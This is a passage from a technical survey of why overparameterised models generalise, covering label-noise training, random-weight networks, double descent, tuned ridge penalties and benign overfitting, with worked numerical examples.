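Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, proved that adding label noise can lower test error. Each input in their problem has one part that carries a weak signal about the class and another that is random. Ordinary gradient descent on a two-layer network drives the training loss towards zero by memorising the random parts, and the test error stays at 24% or more. Label noise gradient descent flips each label with a small probability, choosing the flips afresh at every step. Its test error falls to at most 2exp(−Cd/n²), where C is a constant, d is the dimension of each part and n is the number of examples. This bound is nearly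 zero when d is much larger than n².

The flips work because memorising one input's random part depends only on that input's label, so each flip undoes some of the memorising. The model still learns the signal, because all the examples share it and most of their labels are correct at any step. Huang and colleagues saw the same benefit in an image network trained on part of CIFAR-10, and it grew as they added noise to the images. But the flips keep the training loss well above zero, so they act as explicit regularisation that prevents a close fit. They therefore don't help to explain why models that fit closely predict well.

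### Networks with random weights

The optimiser may matter less than these results suggest. If most of a network's exact fits generalise well, almost any way of finding one would work. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* with a method they call Guess & Check. They drew every weight at random between −1 and 1, redrawing them all until the network classified every training image correctly.

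The network was LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, trained to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images. The training sets had only 2 to 32 images, because random answers match 32 two-class labels about once in 4.3 billion tries. The researchers found weights that fitted the training images exactly but misclassified 10,000 test images. Yet the randomly drawn networks had test accuracy comparable to those trained by SGD. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, under which exact fits that generalise well fill much more of the weight space than those that do not.

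This comparison was limited to networks with similar training losses after their weights were rescaled. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged in their slides on the work that SGD would do much better without this condition, because most of the random networks had higher losses.

*Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes the result to the architecture. Random weights in an ordinary network tend to produce simple functions, which generalise if they also fit the training data. The result held when the loss function was changed, but not with an architecture designed without this tendency.

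In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues had already reached a similar view with far more data. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 MNIST images, and repeated the training a million times. They recorded how each trained network labelled 100 test images, which can be labelled in about 10³⁰ ways. For comparison, they drew a million labellings from a Gaussian process, which approximates random networks that fit the training data.

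Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Only 913 labellings appeared in both samples, but they accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process draws. This close agreement may arise largely because the same images in the set of 100 are hard for both methods. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were roughly independent, so similar error rates on each image would produce similar frequencies for whole labellings.

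The strongest evidence that SGD plays more than a minor role comes from Peleg and Hein (2024), who repeated the Guess & Check experiment in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. They produced 2,000 LeNet networks with SGD and 2,000 by drawing weights at random, all of which fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had used, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and random drawing 82.8%. With the smaller, standard starting scale, SGD's average rose to 96.3%. Random drawing was unaffected, because rescaling a layer of this network does not change its classifications.

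The large starting weights had handicapped SGD. They produced extreme scores, so the loss and its gradient almost vanished as soon as the network classified every image correctly, and training effectively stopped with a small margin. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by random drawing, and it improved nearly all of them. On this task, random exact fits were about 33 points better than chance and SGD added another 13 or 14, so both the architecture and the optimiser mattered.

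Their tests of network size support the same conclusion. Wider networks improved SGD's accuracy but left the accuracy of random drawing about the same, so the benefit of width came from the optimiser. Extra depth reduced the accuracy of random drawing and either reduced SGD's or left it unchanged. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, as these training sets were tiny.

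Peleg and Hein object that the Gaussian process used by Mingard and colleagues is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Mingard and colleagues cite evidence that it is accurate at finite widths too. The experiments differ so much in data, width and sampling method that both results could be right. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) also describe the experimental results as seemingly contradictory.

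Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, have since proved that random exact fits can generalise, at least when a small network explains the data. They consider ReLU networks of width W and depth D, drawn uniformly from all those with bounded weights that fit n examples to within a small tolerance. If a network of width w and depth d matches the true function closely enough, the probability that a prediction falls outside the tolerance is at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof shows that a small network has so many near-copies among the larger ones that together they outweigh the exact fits that generalise badly.

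For example, a network of width 1,000 and depth 10 has about nine million weights. If a network of width 10 and depth 3 suffices, wdWD is 300,000, so the guarantee needs far fewer examples than there are weights. The guarantee is much weaker when some labels are wrong. If a fraction ε is corrupted, Madhow and Wang's limit on the error is about Wε for suitably deep networks and enough data. At width 1,000, this limit is uninformative unless fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong, though the actual error may be much lower.

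## From 2018: Test error that falls, rises and falls again

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) measured test error for one method at a time as the model grew past the interpolation threshold, the size at which it can first fit the training data exactly. Test error followed the textbook U-shaped curve at first, falling and then rising to a sharp peak at the threshold, but it fell again as the model grew further. They named this curve double descent.

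Their clearest experiment used random Fourier features. The model is a weighted sum of N waves with random, fixed frequencies, so it is linear in the weights, which are all that training chooses. They fitted 10,000 MNIST digits by least squares, and when many exact fits existed, they chose the one whose weights had the smallest norm. The fit first became exact at N = 10,000, where the classifier had no predictive ability. With more waves, the test error dropped below the lowest point of the U. A Gaussian kernel machine, which is the limit of infinitely many waves, had a lower test error than every finite model.

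Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to smoother fits. Every model past the threshold has zero training error, but a larger class contains exact fits with smaller norms. They illustrated this by fitting ten data points with random ReLU features. The scaled norm fell from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000, and the fit looked much smoother. A small norm helps only if smooth functions suit the data, so a second descent is not guaranteed.

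They also trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 images of digits. The threshold came at about 40,000 parameters (the number of examples times the number of classes), or about 50 hidden units. Networks below the threshold started from the trained weights of a smaller network, while those above it started from random weights. This change in starting weights could itself have caused a peak at the threshold, but the peak also appeared, with more scatter, when every network started from random weights.

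Belkin and colleagues used the same count to estimate that fitting ImageNet might take a billion parameters, and suggested that the classical U-shaped curve was the better guide for many ImageNet networks. This seems too cautious if fit is measured by classification accuracy, since the 2016 Inception network matched 99.5% of ImageNet's training labels with far fewer parameters.

Vallet and colleagues had already found the peak in 1989, in minimum-norm linear regression on artificial data. The physicist Manfred Opper analysed similar curves in the 1990s, and Robert Duin showed them on real data in 2000. Wilson cites this history as evidence that double descent is not unique to deep learning. Belkin and colleagues suggest that most people had missed the peak because statisticians usually worked with a small fixed set of features or added regularisation, and neural-network practitioners stopped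 training early. The peak is also narrow, so experiments that test only a few widely spaced model sizes can easily miss it.

### Formulas for the peak

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, derived the whole curve for minimum-norm linear regression with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. Suppose there are n examples and p weights, with g = p/n. The signal strength r² is the squared length of the true weight vector, and σ² is the noise variance. The excess error is the test error minus σ². As n and p grow in proportion, it approaches

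σ² g/(1 − g)  when g is below 1

r²(1 − 1/g) + σ²/(g − 1)  when g is above 1

The table works this out for r² = 5 and σ² = 1.

| g | Examples if p = 1,000 | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1,111 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 909 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 500 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.6 |

The peak in test error comes entirely from variance. Fitting the labels means solving Xw = y for the weights w, where each row of the matrix X is a training input. The singular values of X measure how much the inputs vary along different directions, and solving for w divides the noise along each direction by that direction's singular value. With a singular value of 0.01, noise of size 1 becomes an error of 100 in the weights. As p approaches n, the smallest singular values approach zero and the variance grows without limit. Further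 past the threshold, they move away from zero and the weight can be spread over more features, so the variance falls.

Other designs can have several such points. In *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026), augmenting 100 examples with copies whose coordinates were shuffled within small blocks produced extra peaks.

The minimum-norm interpolator is biased because it always lies in the span of the training inputs. This span covers only n of the p dimensions, so on average it captures a fraction 1/g of the signal and misses the rest.

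In this model, excess error falls again past the threshold, but only to about 3.5, near g = 1.8, compared with 1 at g = 0.5. As g grows further, it rises towards 5, the excess error of a model that always predicts zero. This happens because the model already contains every relevant feature and r² stays fixed, so increasing p only spreads the same signal over more directions.

It is more natural to hold p fixed and read the table from the bottom up, which shows the effect of adding data. With 1,000 weights, increasing the number of examples from 500 to 909 triples the excess error. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this version of the curve.

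Extra features can help when they add information that the model lacked. Hastie and colleagues also consider a model that is given only some of the relevant features and captures more of the signal as features are added. If the missing share of the signal is 1/(1 + g), with r² and σ² as before, their formula puts the lowest error at about g = 5.3, well past the threshold. But the error there is 4.6, only slightly lower than the error from always predicting zero.

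The curve is far more favourable when each feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden factors. Error keeps falling past the threshold because the measurement noise averages out over many features. Such inputs have very unequal variances in different directions, which is also central to the theory of benign interpolation.

### Larger networks, longer training and more data

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the test-error peak in modern networks. They varied the width of ResNet18, a standard image network, and trained each version for 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10. In some runs they assigned random wrong labels to up to 20% of the training images and kept those labels fixed throughout training.

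Label noise made the peak much more pronounced. With the original CIFAR-10 labels, test error only levelled off around the threshold, and the plateau grew into a peak as Nakkiran and colleagues added noise. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the peak appeared even without added noise. They think the cause is a mismatch between the data and what the model can represent. They imagine replacing the random errors with a deterministic pattern too complicated for the networks to learn. A perfect predictor would then make no more errors than with the original labels, but the networks' test error would peak just as it does with random errors.

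Anything that made the training set harder to fit, including more noise, more examples or augmentation, moved the peak towards larger networks. To describe this, the researchers defined a procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which it reaches nearly zero training error, on average. This number depends on the network, the labels and the length of training. They hypothesised that increasing effective model complexity lowers test error when it is well below or well above the actual number of examples, and may raise test error when the two are close. They acknowledge that the hypothesis is informal. They had no principled cut-off for "nearly zero" and used 10%, and they could not say in advance how close the two numbers had to be for test error to be at risk of rising, so the hypothesis is more useful for organising the existing results than for predicting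 new ones.

Researchers also examined training time, since a network can fit more examples when it trains for longer. With 20% label noise, the test error of a large network fell, rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels, and fell again. The test error of a medium-sized network that could barely fit the data fell and then rose, so stopping early was best. A small network's test error fell throughout training. In some runs with 10% noise, the test error was lower at the end of training than at its first minimum, so stopping at the first rise would have produced a less accurate model.

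More data could also make results worse, as in the linear table. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to translate German into English. At some model sizes, training on 18,000 sentence pairs gave a higher test loss than training on 4,000, because the larger set had moved the peak to those sizes. The effect was milder for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where four times as much data gave no improvement over a range of model sizes.

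Their intuition resembles the linear explanation. At the threshold a network has effectively one way to fit the data, and forcing it to fit a few wrong labels damages its predictions elsewhere. A larger network has many exact fits, and training can find one that fits the wrong labels with less damage. If so, averaging several networks should help most near the threshold, and they found that it did. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) reports a similar result with 20% label noise, where test loss peaked for single networks but not for the averaged predictions of eight noisy training runs. The peak also persisted when all the labels were random. These results are good evidence that the peak comes largely from relying on a single fit, although *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) still describes a complete theory as elusive.

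Practitioners may rarely see the peak. *Deep Double Descent* reports that it often disappears when training is stopped at the best point, with at least one exception, ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes that double descent is generally absent from studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. For language models, this is probably in part because training often stops well before they fit the data exactly.

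### What a tuned ridge penalty does

Adding some regularisation does not always remove the peak. It appeared in the translation models despite label smoothing and in some convolutional networks despite weight decay. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when the penalty is set to its optimal strength.

For the linear model with uncorrelated inputs, the best penalty strength is λ = pσ²/r², if the training loss is the sum of the squared errors, not their average. With p = 1,000 and the values in the table, λ is 200 for any number of examples. The penalty reduces the noise that enters the weights. Along a direction with singular value s, it multiplies the noise by s/(s² + λ) instead of 1/s. With λ = 200, this factor never exceeds 0.036, however small s is.

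The effect is largest at the threshold:

| g | Excess error, no penalty | Excess error, best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.6 |
| 1 | infinite | 1.8 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 4.61 | 4.59 |

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that, with the best penalty, adding an example never raises the expected error in this model. With that penalty, the excess error is the average, over random inputs, of a sum with one term σ²/(s² + λ) for each direction. A new example adds a row to X, which cannot shrink any singular value, so no term can grow. They proved a similar result for model size, where the model is fitted to a random projection of the inputs onto fewer dimensions.

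They also trained five-layer convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-100, with different amounts of weight decay. With too little weight decay, test error had the peak, but with the best amount for each width, it fell almost steadily as the networks grew wider. No single amount was best for all widths, so a researcher who fixes the weight decay and varies only the width may still see a peak.

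Exceptions exist even in two dimensions. In one of their constructions, 98% of inputs lie along one axis with label 1, and 2% lie along the other with a label of +20 or −20 at random. Even with the best λ, the error rises slightly, from below 8.157 with one training example to above 8.179 with two. The noisy axis needs a strong penalty and the clean one needs none, but ridge regression applies the same λ to both.

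The peak in test error therefore occurs mainly in models that can barely fit their data and have too little regularisation. Far past the threshold, omitting the penalty barely increases the linear model's test error. Still, Hastie and colleagues proved that when the inputs are uncorrelated the best λ is always above zero, so an exact fit is never quite optimal in that setting.

With other inputs, the best penalty can be zero or even negative. In work first posted in 2018, Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez reported this for real high-dimensional data and attributed it to implicit ridge regularisation. Suppose a dataset has a few useful features and 10,000 irrelevant ones, each with variance 0.01. Least squares depends on the inputs through the products between pairs of examples. The irrelevant features add about 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 to each example's product with itself and very little to the other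 products. This has nearly the same effect as using the useful features alone with a ridge penalty of 100. If the best total penalty is 60, the best explicit penalty λ is therefore about −40.

A negative λ therefore cancels excess regularisation that the data already supply. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) gives a precise theory of the effect and finds that zero or negative penalties can also help certain two-layer networks. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) reports that the effect occurs in certain high-dimensional problems with moderate signal-to-noise ratios. These results do not show that weight decay is useless for networks in general.

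In *More Is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, Simon and colleagues (2023) proved that more random features and more examples always lower the error of random-feature regression if the ridge penalty is tuned. For a class of tasks in which the importance of successive patterns falls off as a power law, they also proved that near-optimal test error requires a training error much smaller than the test error. Standard image tasks, with kernels derived from convolutional networks, fell into this class. The best penalty for these tasks is small enough to let the model fit the training data almost exactly.

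### Two ways of adding parameters

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, object that some of the original curves join two different experiments. Belkin and colleagues had also reported double descent for decision trees, which predict by sorting inputs into groups called leaves. They first gave a single tree more leaves, until it could grow no further, and then averaged more and more full-sized trees. Both steps add parameters, but averaging reduces variance and generally does no harm. When Curth and colleagues varied each quantity separately, error followed a U or L shape as they added leaves and fell steadily as they added trees. They could move or remove the peak by changing when they switched from adding leaves to adding trees. The experiment with boosting, which builds trees in sequence to correct earlier errors, also joined two experiments in this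 way.

The objection is less obvious for random Fourier features, where the researchers seem only to add features. Curth and colleagues proved that the minimum-norm interpolator is equivalent to a two-step method that finds n combinations of the features without using the labels, then fits n coefficients to them. Below the threshold, each new feature adds a coefficient to fit, but above it the number of coefficients stays at n and a new feature only improves the combinations. By separating these two effects, they could move the peaks away from the threshold, and they found second descents in models that never fit their training data exactly.

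Curth and colleagues also proposed a different measure of complexity. All these methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, so the effective number of parameters on a set of inputs can be defined as the sum of the squared weights, averaged over those inputs and multiplied by the number of training examples, n. A method that averages the labels of the k nearest examples has n/k effective parameters. When linear regression fits the training data exactly, its prediction for each training input uses only that example's own label, so the effective number of parameters on the training inputs is n, however many features there are. On new inputs, the effective number can fall as features are added. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the effective number of parameters on new inputs, the double descent curves became U-shaped.

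This folding follows partly from how the new measure is defined. For a given set of weights, the variance of a prediction is σ² times the sum of their squares, so the measure is essentially the variance rescaled. In the formulas of Hastie and colleagues, the variance is the same at g = 10 as at g = 0.1, so a model with ten parameters per example counts as no more complex than one with 0.1. This explains the second descent, but someone choosing a model size still can't work out the measure from the number of parameters alone.

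The separation into two effects is more convincing, at least for trees and boosting, where the experimenters chose when to switch. With random features, the switch happens automatically at the threshold, so anyone who keeps adding features without a penalty will see test error peak there. Curth and colleagues left open the question of deep networks. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) later measured the effective number of parameters in networks trained on CIFAR-10. Past the threshold, this number kept rising on training images but fell on test images. That fits Wilson's observation that larger models in the second descent can be more compressible.

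### Few labels or none

Unlabelled inputs can themselves produce a peak in test error. When Krijthe and Loog (2016) added unlabelled examples to a least-squares classifier with few labelled ones, test error rose as the total number of inputs approached the number of features, and it rose more steeply than when they added labelled examples. The classifier uses all the inputs to estimate the features' covariance, or how they vary together, and then inverts that estimate, which is nearly singular when the two numbers are close. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that unlabelled inputs could also help remove a peak. They proved that, for correlated Gaussian inputs, a penalty adapted to the inputs' covariance, with the best strength, makes error fall steadily as labelled examples are added. Unlabelled data can supply an estimate of that covariance.

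The evidence for double descent without labels is mixed. Dar, Mayer and colleagues (*Subspace Fitting Meets Regression*, 2020) studied a family of linear problems that runs from ordinary regression to finding the low-dimensional subspace that best describes unlabelled data. Double descent emerged as they supplied more input-output pairs and relaxed the requirement that the subspace's axes be at right angles.

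Lupidi, Gideoni and Jayalath (2023) looked for the peak in autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. In *Does Double Descent Occur in Self-Supervised Learning?* they found that test loss either fell steadily or fell and then rose, with no second fall. But Rahimi, Tirer and Lindenbaum (2024) found double descent in autoencoders when the data were noisy or the test data came from a different source. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) examines the question in image generators that learn to remove added noise.

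The conflicting autoencoder results make sense if the peak in test error depends on noisy targets rather than on human labels. An autoencoder trained on clean inputs can reproduce its targets by copying, so fitting them exactly need not distort its output on new inputs. If the data are noisy, fitting them exactly means fitting the noise too, which can distort that output.

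## From 2019: When fitting noisy labels does no harm

When inputs vary equally in all directions, a minimum-norm fit to noisy labels amplifies the noise, misses much of the signal, or does some of each. But Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* that such a fit can match the labels exactly and still come close to the lowest achievable test error if the inputs have a few directions of high variance and a very large number of directions of low variance. The fit learns the signal from the high-variance directions and spreads the noise across the low-variance ones, where it has little effect on predictions.

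### Two ways of counting directions

Choose the coordinates so that they are uncorrelated, and order their variances from largest to smallest, v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ v₃ and so on. There are n training examples, and the label noise has variance σ². For any k, set aside the k strongest directions and call the rest the tail. The theorem uses two effective ranks of the tail:

r(k) = (sum of the tail variances) / (largest tail variance)

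R(k) = (sum of the tail variances)² / (sum of the squared tail variances)

The ranks r(k) and R(k) both count the directions in the tail but give less weight to the weaker ones. If the tail has m directions of equal variance, both ranks equal m. If it has one direction of variance 1 and a hundred of variance 0.01, r(k) is 2 and R(k) is about 4.

The cut-off k\* is the smallest k for which r(k) is at least bn, where b is a constant greater than 1. Beyond the cut-off, no single direction holds more than a fraction 1/(bn) of the remaining variance. Bartlett and colleagues proved that noise in the labels adds an amount to the test error of order

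σ² ( k\*/n + n/R(k\*) )

The first term is the usual error from estimating k\* weights from n examples. The second is the error from the noise that the tail absorbs, which is small when the tail has far more than n directions of similar variance. Up to constants, the two terms bound the excess error both above and below, so an exact fit is benign only if both are small. If k\* is at least a fixed fraction of n, the excess error is at least a constant times σ².

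The theorem does not give useful values for the constants. It also assumes that each input is a rotated and stretched vector of independent components whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.

### How the weak directions absorb the noise

Suppose there are 1,000 examples. Each input has a strong part, ten numbers with variance 1 that carry the whole signal, and a weak part, 100,000 numbers with variance 0.001 that have nothing to do with the label.

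The weak directions add about 100 to each example's inner product with itself. They typically change the inner product of two different examples by only about 0.3, because their 100,000 terms have random signs and mostly cancel. The strong weights are therefore nearly the same as in ridge regression on the ten strong directions with a penalty of 100, the total variance of the weak directions. Kobak and colleagues had reported this implicit ridge effect.

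The squared inputs add up to about 1,000 in each strong direction. The implied penalty multiplies the signal by 1,000/(1,000 + 100), which shrinks it by about 9%. Squared error depends on the square of the shrinkage, so the shrinkage adds an error of less than 1% of the signal's variance.

This ridge-like fit leaves a gap ε at each training example, mostly the noise in its label. The interpolator closes the gap by adding ε/100 times that example's weak part to the weak weights. The weak part's inner product with itself is 100, so the prediction at that example changes by 100 × ε/100 = ε. Its inner product with the weak part of a new input is only about 0.3, so the prediction there changes by about 0.003ε. The changes from 1,000 examples have random signs and add up to about 0.1σ, which raises the expected squared error by about 0.01σ².

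The formula gives the same figure. Here k\* is 10 and R(10) is 100,000, so n/R is 0.01. The other term, k\*/n, is also 0.01, and least squares on the ten strong directions alone would have an error of roughly 0.01σ². The total is 0.02σ² up to constants, and a large-sample calculation for Gaussian inputs gives 0.018σ². Fitting every noisy label exactly therefore adds less than 1% of the noise variance to the error.

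The balance is easy to upset. The table shows the results of repeating the same calculation with one property of the weak directions changed at a time.

| Weak directions | Variance of each | Total weak variance | Shrinkage of the signal | Excess error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 100 | 9% | 0.018σ² |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 91% | 0.010σ² |
| 1,100 | 0.001 | 1.1 | under 1% | 9σ² |

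In the second row the noise does even less harm, but the implied penalty of 10,000 shrinks the signal to 1,000/11,000 of its size. About 83% of the signal's variance turns into error, so regression fails. Bartlett and colleagues exclude this case by also requiring r(0) to be small compared with n, whereas here it is ten times n.

In the third row, the fit preserves the signal but has too few directions across which to spread the noise. The term n/R is about 0.9, which suggests an excess error close to σ². The calculated value is ten times higher, so the constants matter a great deal here. The error is this large because 1,110 weights and 1,000 examples are close to the interpolation threshold, where very small singular values amplify the noise.

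Interpolation is thus benign in this model only when weak directions far outnumber examples and the total variance in those directions is well below the number of examples. Errors that follow a pattern in the strong directions, as errors in pseudo-labels often do, would still carry over from the ridge-like fit into new predictions.

### Which inputs qualify

If the distribution of the inputs stays fixed while n grows, very few infinite sequences of variances are benign. Suppose the k-th variance is 1/k². The variances beyond k add up to about 1/k, so r(k) is about k and does not reach bn until k is about bn. The cut-off therefore exceeds the number of examples, and the noise always adds at least a constant times σ² to the error. Variances of 1/k decay more slowly, but their sum is infinite. Bartlett and colleagues proved that variances of the form k^(−α) × (ln(k+1))^(−β) are benign only if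 α = 1 and β > 1. Even then, the two noise terms can shrink slowly. With β = 2, they shrink roughly as 1/ln n, so squaring the number of examples only halves them.

Benign overfitting occurs under much broader conditions when the dimension is high but finite. The researchers took variances that decay exponentially and added the same small variance to each of p directions. In this case, an exact fit is benign if and only if p grows faster than n and the total added variance is small compared with n, though not exponentially small. They regard this as the more typical way for benign overfitting to arise, and suggest that a large finite dimension might matter in deep networks too.

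The link to deep networks is loose. Very wide networks, trained from suitable random weights, behave almost like linear models in those weights (the neural tangent kernel approximation). The variances in that linear model can decay slowly, as the theorem requires, but its features are not built from independent components. Bartlett and colleagues therefore say that their results do not apply directly even to these very wide networks, and they call the setting somewhat unrealistic.

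### Adding an explicit penalty

Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, extended the theorem to any strength of ridge penalty and gave a sharper account of what happens to the signal. Let T be the total variance of the weak directions. An explicit penalty λ simply adds to it, and the excess error is at most of the order of three parts:

- all of the signal's variance that lies in the weak directions, since the fit learns almost nothing there
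- ((λ + T)/n)² times the sum of θᵢ²/vᵢ over the strong directions, where θᵢ is the true weight in direction i
- σ² times k/n + n × (sum of the squared weak variances)/(λ + T)²

Raising λ shrinks the signal more and lets less noise through, so the best λ depends on how strong the signal is compared with the noise. In the example with T = 100, if the signal's variance equals σ², the best λ is about 12, which lowers the excess error only from 0.0268σ² to 0.0265σ². If the signal's variance is 16σ², the best λ is about −46, which lowers the excess error from 0.15σ² to 0.09σ².

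Negative penalties are useful only with a tail like this one, where a long plateau of weak directions follows a few strong ones. If the variances decay quickly instead, the tail provides too little regularisation and an explicit penalty has to make up for it. That penalty can still be tiny. In one of Tsigler and Bartlett's examples, with a penalty of n × exp(−n^(1/3)), excess error vanishes as n grows. At n = 1,000, where each variance in the example is about 10% smaller than the one before, the penalty is about 0.05.

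### Classification when regression fails

A classifier uses only the sign of the prediction, and multiplying every prediction by 0.09 leaves all the signs unchanged. This is the main reason classification can remain accurate under shrinkage that ruins regression. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues, 2020) made the comparison exact for Gaussian inputs.

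Suppose that one strong coordinate, scaled to have variance 1, determines the answer. The fitted model's prediction is S times this coordinate plus a contribution from all the other coordinates, which has mean zero and standard deviation C. Muthukumar and colleagues call S survival and C contamination. The two kinds of error, measured against the true answers without noise, are

squared error = (1 − S)² + C²

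classification error = 1/2 − arctan(S/C)/π

Low squared error requires S close to 1 and C close to 0, while low classification error only requires C to be much smaller than S.

The second row of the table becomes a classification problem if the label is the sign of the strong coordinate and 10% of the training labels are flipped. Survival is then about 0.06 and contamination about 0.10, which gives a classification error of 33%. Spreading the same total weak variance of 10,000 over ten million directions, each with variance 0.001, leaves survival at about 0.06, and the signal still shrinks by 91% in regression. But contamination falls to about 0.013 because it is spread more thinly across the additional weak directions, and the classification error falls to 7%.

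Muthukumar and colleagues proved a general version for data with n^p weights, of which n^r belong to strong directions that together hold a fraction n^(−q) of the total variance. As n grows:

- If q is below 1 − r, both regression and classification succeed.
- If q is between 1 − r and 1 − r + (p − 1)/2, classification error goes to zero, while regression does no better than always predicting zero.
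- If q is above that range, classification does no better than chance.

Flipping a fixed fraction of labels does not move these boundaries, provided the fraction is below one half. The example with ten million weak directions has p = 7/3, r = 1/3 and q = 1, which puts it in the middle range. With 100,000 weak directions, p is 5/3, and q = 1 lies exactly on the upper boundary.

These formulas are for the minimum-norm interpolator of labels coded as +1 and −1, while classifiers usually train on the logistic loss and approach the maximum-margin separator. The two solutions often coincide. Muthukumar and colleagues proved that with enough weak directions every training example becomes a support vector, which lies exactly on the margin, so the maximum-margin separator's output equals the +1 or −1 label on every example. For n training examples whose inputs have equal variance in all directions,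 more than 10n ln n + n − 1 weights are enough, or about 70,000 for 1,000 examples. In their simulations, far fewer weights were enough. They also found that margin-based bounds were uninformative in such settings, which counts against using the margin to explain why these classifiers predict well.

Label noise can remove part of classification's advantage. Tsigler, Chamon and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution*, studied two clusters of inputs with opposite centres and randomly flipped labels. When the centres are very far apart, their guarantee shows benign overfitting under the same conditions as in regression. They have no matching lower bound on the error with flipped labels, so the true conditions might be milder. They also proved that, without flipped labels, a larger ridge penalty cannot significantly improve classification once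 the tail has a high effective rank.

### Other norms and less regular data

The ridge argument depends on the Euclidean norm, which gives an explicit formula for the solution. Other norms usually give no such formula, and most earlier proofs relied on special properties of Gaussian inputs. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) avoids relying on either. Its analysis covers inputs with independent coordinates whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, and the ℓp norm for every p above 1, including p = ∞, where the norm is the largest absolute weight.

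Their proof also splits the coordinates into strong and weak ones. For each choice of strong weights, they ask how large the weak weights must be to close the remaining gaps. If there are enough weak coordinates, the required size is nearly proportional to the Euclidean length of the vector of gaps, whichever of these norms the interpolator minimises. Keeping the norm small therefore requires keeping the sum of squared gaps small, so the strong weights end up close to the ordinary least-squares solution.

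The norm still affects how weak the weak coordinates must be. With m weak coordinates of variance v, the Euclidean case requires mv to be much smaller than n and m to be much larger than n, which agrees with Bartlett and colleagues. For p = ∞, the first requirement becomes that m²v is much smaller than n. In the original example, mv is 100, well below n = 1,000, but m²v is ten million, so the variance would have to be well below 10⁻⁷ instead of 0.001. Since the optimiser Adam selects the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible in some regimes, data that are benign for gradient descent may not be benign for Adam. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so violating them does not prove that Adam fails.

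With the ℓ1 norm, by contrast, the excess error falls slowly as the number of weights per example grows. For Gaussian inputs of equal variance, this happens whenever few true weights are nonzero, not only when one is. The excess error is about σ²/ln(d/n), where d is the number of weights and n the number of examples, so it is about 0.22σ² with 100 weights per example and 0.11σ² with 10,000. Some researchers had conjectured that it would not go to zero, but Wang and colleagues proved this rate in 2022. Kur and Pathak (2026), in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, derived the same rate with geometric methods that do not need the usual Gaussian comparison theorem, although they still assume Gaussian inputs.

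Barzilai and Shamir showed that the Gaussian assumption is essential here. They replaced the Gaussian coordinates with ones that take only two values, one positive and one negative, with equal probability. For suitable noise, the excess error of the ℓ1 interpolator is then at least of order σ² log n with constant probability, so it grows with the number of examples. Such inputs are about as well behaved as non-Gaussian data can be, so variances alone do not determine whether an exact fit is harmless. For norms with p strictly between 1 and ∞, however, Adamczak and colleagues proved sufficient conditions for benign overfitting that cover inputs with only mild limits on their moments, which allows heavier tails than the other proofs do.

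Small changes to the model can also alter the conditions. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (Kondo, 2025) adds an intercept to the maximum-margin classifier in a setting that Hashimoto and colleagues had analysed without one. An intercept is equivalent to an extra coordinate equal to 1 for every example. This makes the examples more alike, so the proof requires a larger total variance, particularly when labels are noisy. When variance is equal in all directions, the new requirement is weaker than the existing ones and changes nothing. Kondo notes that in other cases it may be an artefact of the proof.

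### Two-layer networks and attention

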